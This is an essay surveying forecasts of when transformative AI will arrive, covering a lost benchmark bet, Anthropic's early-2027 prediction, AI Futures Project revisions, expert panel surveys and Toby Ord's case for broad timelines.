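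In April 2022, a blogger wrote that AI had a more than 30% chance of becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu responded by listing seven milestones and offering to bet that no more than one would happen, either by January 2026 at even odds or by January 2030 at odds of 3 to 1 in their favour. One person took each bet.

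Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, two years before the earlier deadline. They had not yet formally lost when Barnett gave up, but he thought they almost certainly would. He also reviewed the flaws in each milestone.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| AI scores over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test | The trend already pointed to over 90% within a few years |
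| A company uses $1 billion of hardware, or 10^30 operations, to train one model | The trend at the time would have got there in about three and a half years |
| AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only routine methods |
| AI solves over 80% of the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Some incorrect programs pass the test |
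| AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | This may be easier than experts had suggested |
| A robot loads and empties a dishwasher at about human speed without breaking anything | He still thought the bet was right about this one |
| Tesla's self-driving system makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most human drivers cover far more than 100,000 miles in a lifetime |

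Barnett was shocked by how poor his reasoning had been. For example, he had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH, and when he finally downloaded it, he found problems that ordinary mathematical software could solve.

The bet is less damaging to the four-year claim than it looks, because it was about tests and demonstrations. On the 2030 version, Barnett and Besiroglu stood to win $1,500 or lose $500, so it was worth taking if they had more than a one-in-four chance of winning. Barnett said from the start that he expected to lose, and he thought good benchmark scores were a very long way from a changed economy. Over two years, he moved his date for AI that does very well in college exams from about 2030 to 2025, and his date for AI that radically changes human life from about 2070 to 2047. Sceptics about AI's capabilities have a poor record since 2022, but sceptics about its effect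 on the economy have been right so far.

### Anthropic's forecast for early 2027

Some forecasts of very early arrival look likely to fail too. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. The company meant systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run in millions of copies.

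In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in the autumn of 2025, Ryan Greenblatt gave Anthropic's prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He worked backwards from March 2027 to show what it would require. AI would have to make research engineers about 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, three times as fast by June and five times as fast by September. By December it would have to do virtually all research engineering by itself. He thought this progress would be far faster than any existing trend.

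It is now December, and AI still mostly assists Anthropic's researchers instead of replacing them, according to METR's interviews. Greenblatt proposed calling Anthropic's forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously could not automate AI research by the start of July 2027. On present evidence he will probably be right, but one failed 50% forecast would not show that Anthropic was forecasting badly.

But Greenblatt also underestimated the pace of 2026. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year, well below the 1.7 implied by METR's report. Greenblatt had also extended METR's trend for benchmark tasks to the end of 2026 and got a task length of three hours at an 80% success rate. In May, METR measured slightly more than three hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and some other estimates for the same model are higher.

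Greenblatt is sceptical about early 2027, but not about the whole four-year window. He said AI at least as capable as Anthropic had described was "plausible in 5 years" and more likely than not within ten.

### The AI Futures forecasts, from 2027 to 2032 and back

The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough to show how much they change. In its AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, AI passed human level in mid-2027 and became superintelligent by early 2028. A contributor's post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The scenario's timeline was earlier than some of its authors' median forecasts. Eli Lifland, for example, expected a superhuman coder in 2030.

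| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2032 | A new model in which AI helps research less before full automation |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Coding agents had improved faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods based on coding speed and revenue |
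| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher (SAR), a harder milestone | 2027 | 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. At that pace, a milestone due two years after April 2025 would arrive after about three years, in the spring of 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At 80%, the same milestone would arrive in October 2027.

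By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the acceleration caused by AI was five months ahead of the scenario. Other measures, such as the task lengths that Naam calculates for OpenAI and Google, are far behind the scenario. A single percentage for the pace of progress does not show these differences.

These swings show partly that the forecasters follow the evidence and partly that their forecasts are unstable. The changes of April and November followed new data about coding agents and about Anthropic. But the AI Futures Project said that the lengthening in December 2025 came more from improvements to its model than from new evidence. If rewriting the model moves a forecast by three to five years, the forecast was never accurate to within a year or two.

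In December 2025, Lifland's own version of the model gave a date of late 2030, but he moved his forecast to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of data. METR then reported an acceleration that pointed to an earlier date and that the August model had treated as very unlikely. Unknown errors can make the true date earlier or later than the forecast, so sceptics cannot treat them as a reason for confidence.

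The ranges around these medians are also very wide. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive until after October 2070. Even in December 2025, when his forecast was at its longest, he gave a 10% chance of one by mid-2027. An automated coder falls far short of a transformed economy, but a forecaster who sees a 10% chance of one by mid-2027 can hardly put the chance of transformation within four years at zero.

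### One report and many changed minds

Patel's forecast changed more than Lifland's and did so in about three months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects it by 2030 and thinks it could plausibly come in 2027. He had watched AI progress in fields where a computer can check the answers, and came to think AI research would go the same way.

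So many people changing their minds in one month is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of it comes from a single source. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls METR's report the most influential new evidence. The people most alarmed also belong to a small community in which many know one another. If ten forecasters shorten their timelines after reading the same report, that is roughly as much evidence as one forecaster doing so. If the report turned out to be wrong, most of them would have to lengthen their timelines again.

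They do have other evidence. Patel relies heavily on the autumn's mathematical results, which anyone can check. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November changes were overdue, because the AI companies had been describing a similar pace for months. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Opus 5.5. A forecaster who can see that the next revision will be towards earlier dates should make it at once.

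### What the expert surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, and superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events. This panel depends less on one small community, and most of its members expect slower change.

The best-known figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is 23% for "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. The survey asked what share of panel members would say, at the end of 2030, that events best matched this scenario rather than the slow or moderate one. Many people instead read the figure as the probability that the rapid scenario will happen. The institute first presented it that way too, but corrected its wording after readers objected,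 according to the discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

An expert could answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid", or because they are nearly certain that 23% of a divided panel will choose it. The rapid scenario could also be the closest match even if events fall well short of it. So the figure is not the probability of transformation, although it would be an odd answer from a panel that considered very fast progress impossible. One member, quoted by the Ukrainian news site bin.ua, gave the usual sceptical reason that radical change in large systems takes longer than four or five years.

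*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May 2026, in which participants forecast AGI directly. AGI here means AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical parts of their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

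Together, these answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 (80% × 25%). Spreading that chance evenly over the years until then gives roughly 7% by the end of 2030. The experts would presumably assign less of it to the early years, so their real figure may be a few per cent. That is low, but still several times the 1% that "effectively ruled out" implies.

The same experts expect more from AI by 2040 than their dates for AGI suggest. On average, they give a 24% chance that AI's impact by then will be comparable to that of agriculture, and another 11% that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Expectations had risen slightly among those who had answered the same question nine months earlier.

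The panel has also underestimated near-term AI progress on some questions. Its median expert expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

An earlier miss was larger. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. At a steady rate, that is about 6% a year. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution ten months after the report. One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecast, but both errors were in the same direction, and the panel gave its dates for AGI before most of the year's big results.

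### The case for broad timelines

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that nobody should hold either short or long timelines. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone who settles on a narrow range must assume that nearly everyone who disagrees is wrong. Many of these people are also very unsure of their own forecasts. When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts was 2030, but his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

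Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. He gives about a 20% chance that it arrives within five years, which suggests about 15% within four. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. This is a lower threshold than an industrial revolution, so his probability would be smaller under a stricter definition.

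He concludes from this that governments should prepare for transformative AI to arrive early even if they think it unlikely, as a mayor should prepare for an eruption if a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year. But he doesn't think people should abandon slow projects, because a book that needs five years to have any influence loses only about a fifth of its expected value if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first.

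Ord makes a good case against ruling anything out, but we can infer little about the next four years from the breadth of a distribution alone. An 80% interval from 6 to 100 years is almost as broad as his and implies less than a 10% chance of transformative AI within four years. Choosing between the two distributions requires detailed evidence about chips, adoption and research, which the argument for breadth was supposed to make less decisive.

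His argument from disagreement is also weaker when some people have seen more evidence than others. METR's researchers saw data that Anthropic withheld from everyone else, so they may be justified in holding a narrower range than outsiders. But the disagreement has continued since their report, and Kokotajlo's and Erdil's dates are still more than a decade apart.

Almost nothing that happens in the next few years could contradict a forecast that runs from 3 to 100 years. Someone with such a forecast can still make testable short-term predictions, as Greenblatt did when he said what he expected AI to be able to do by early 2027.
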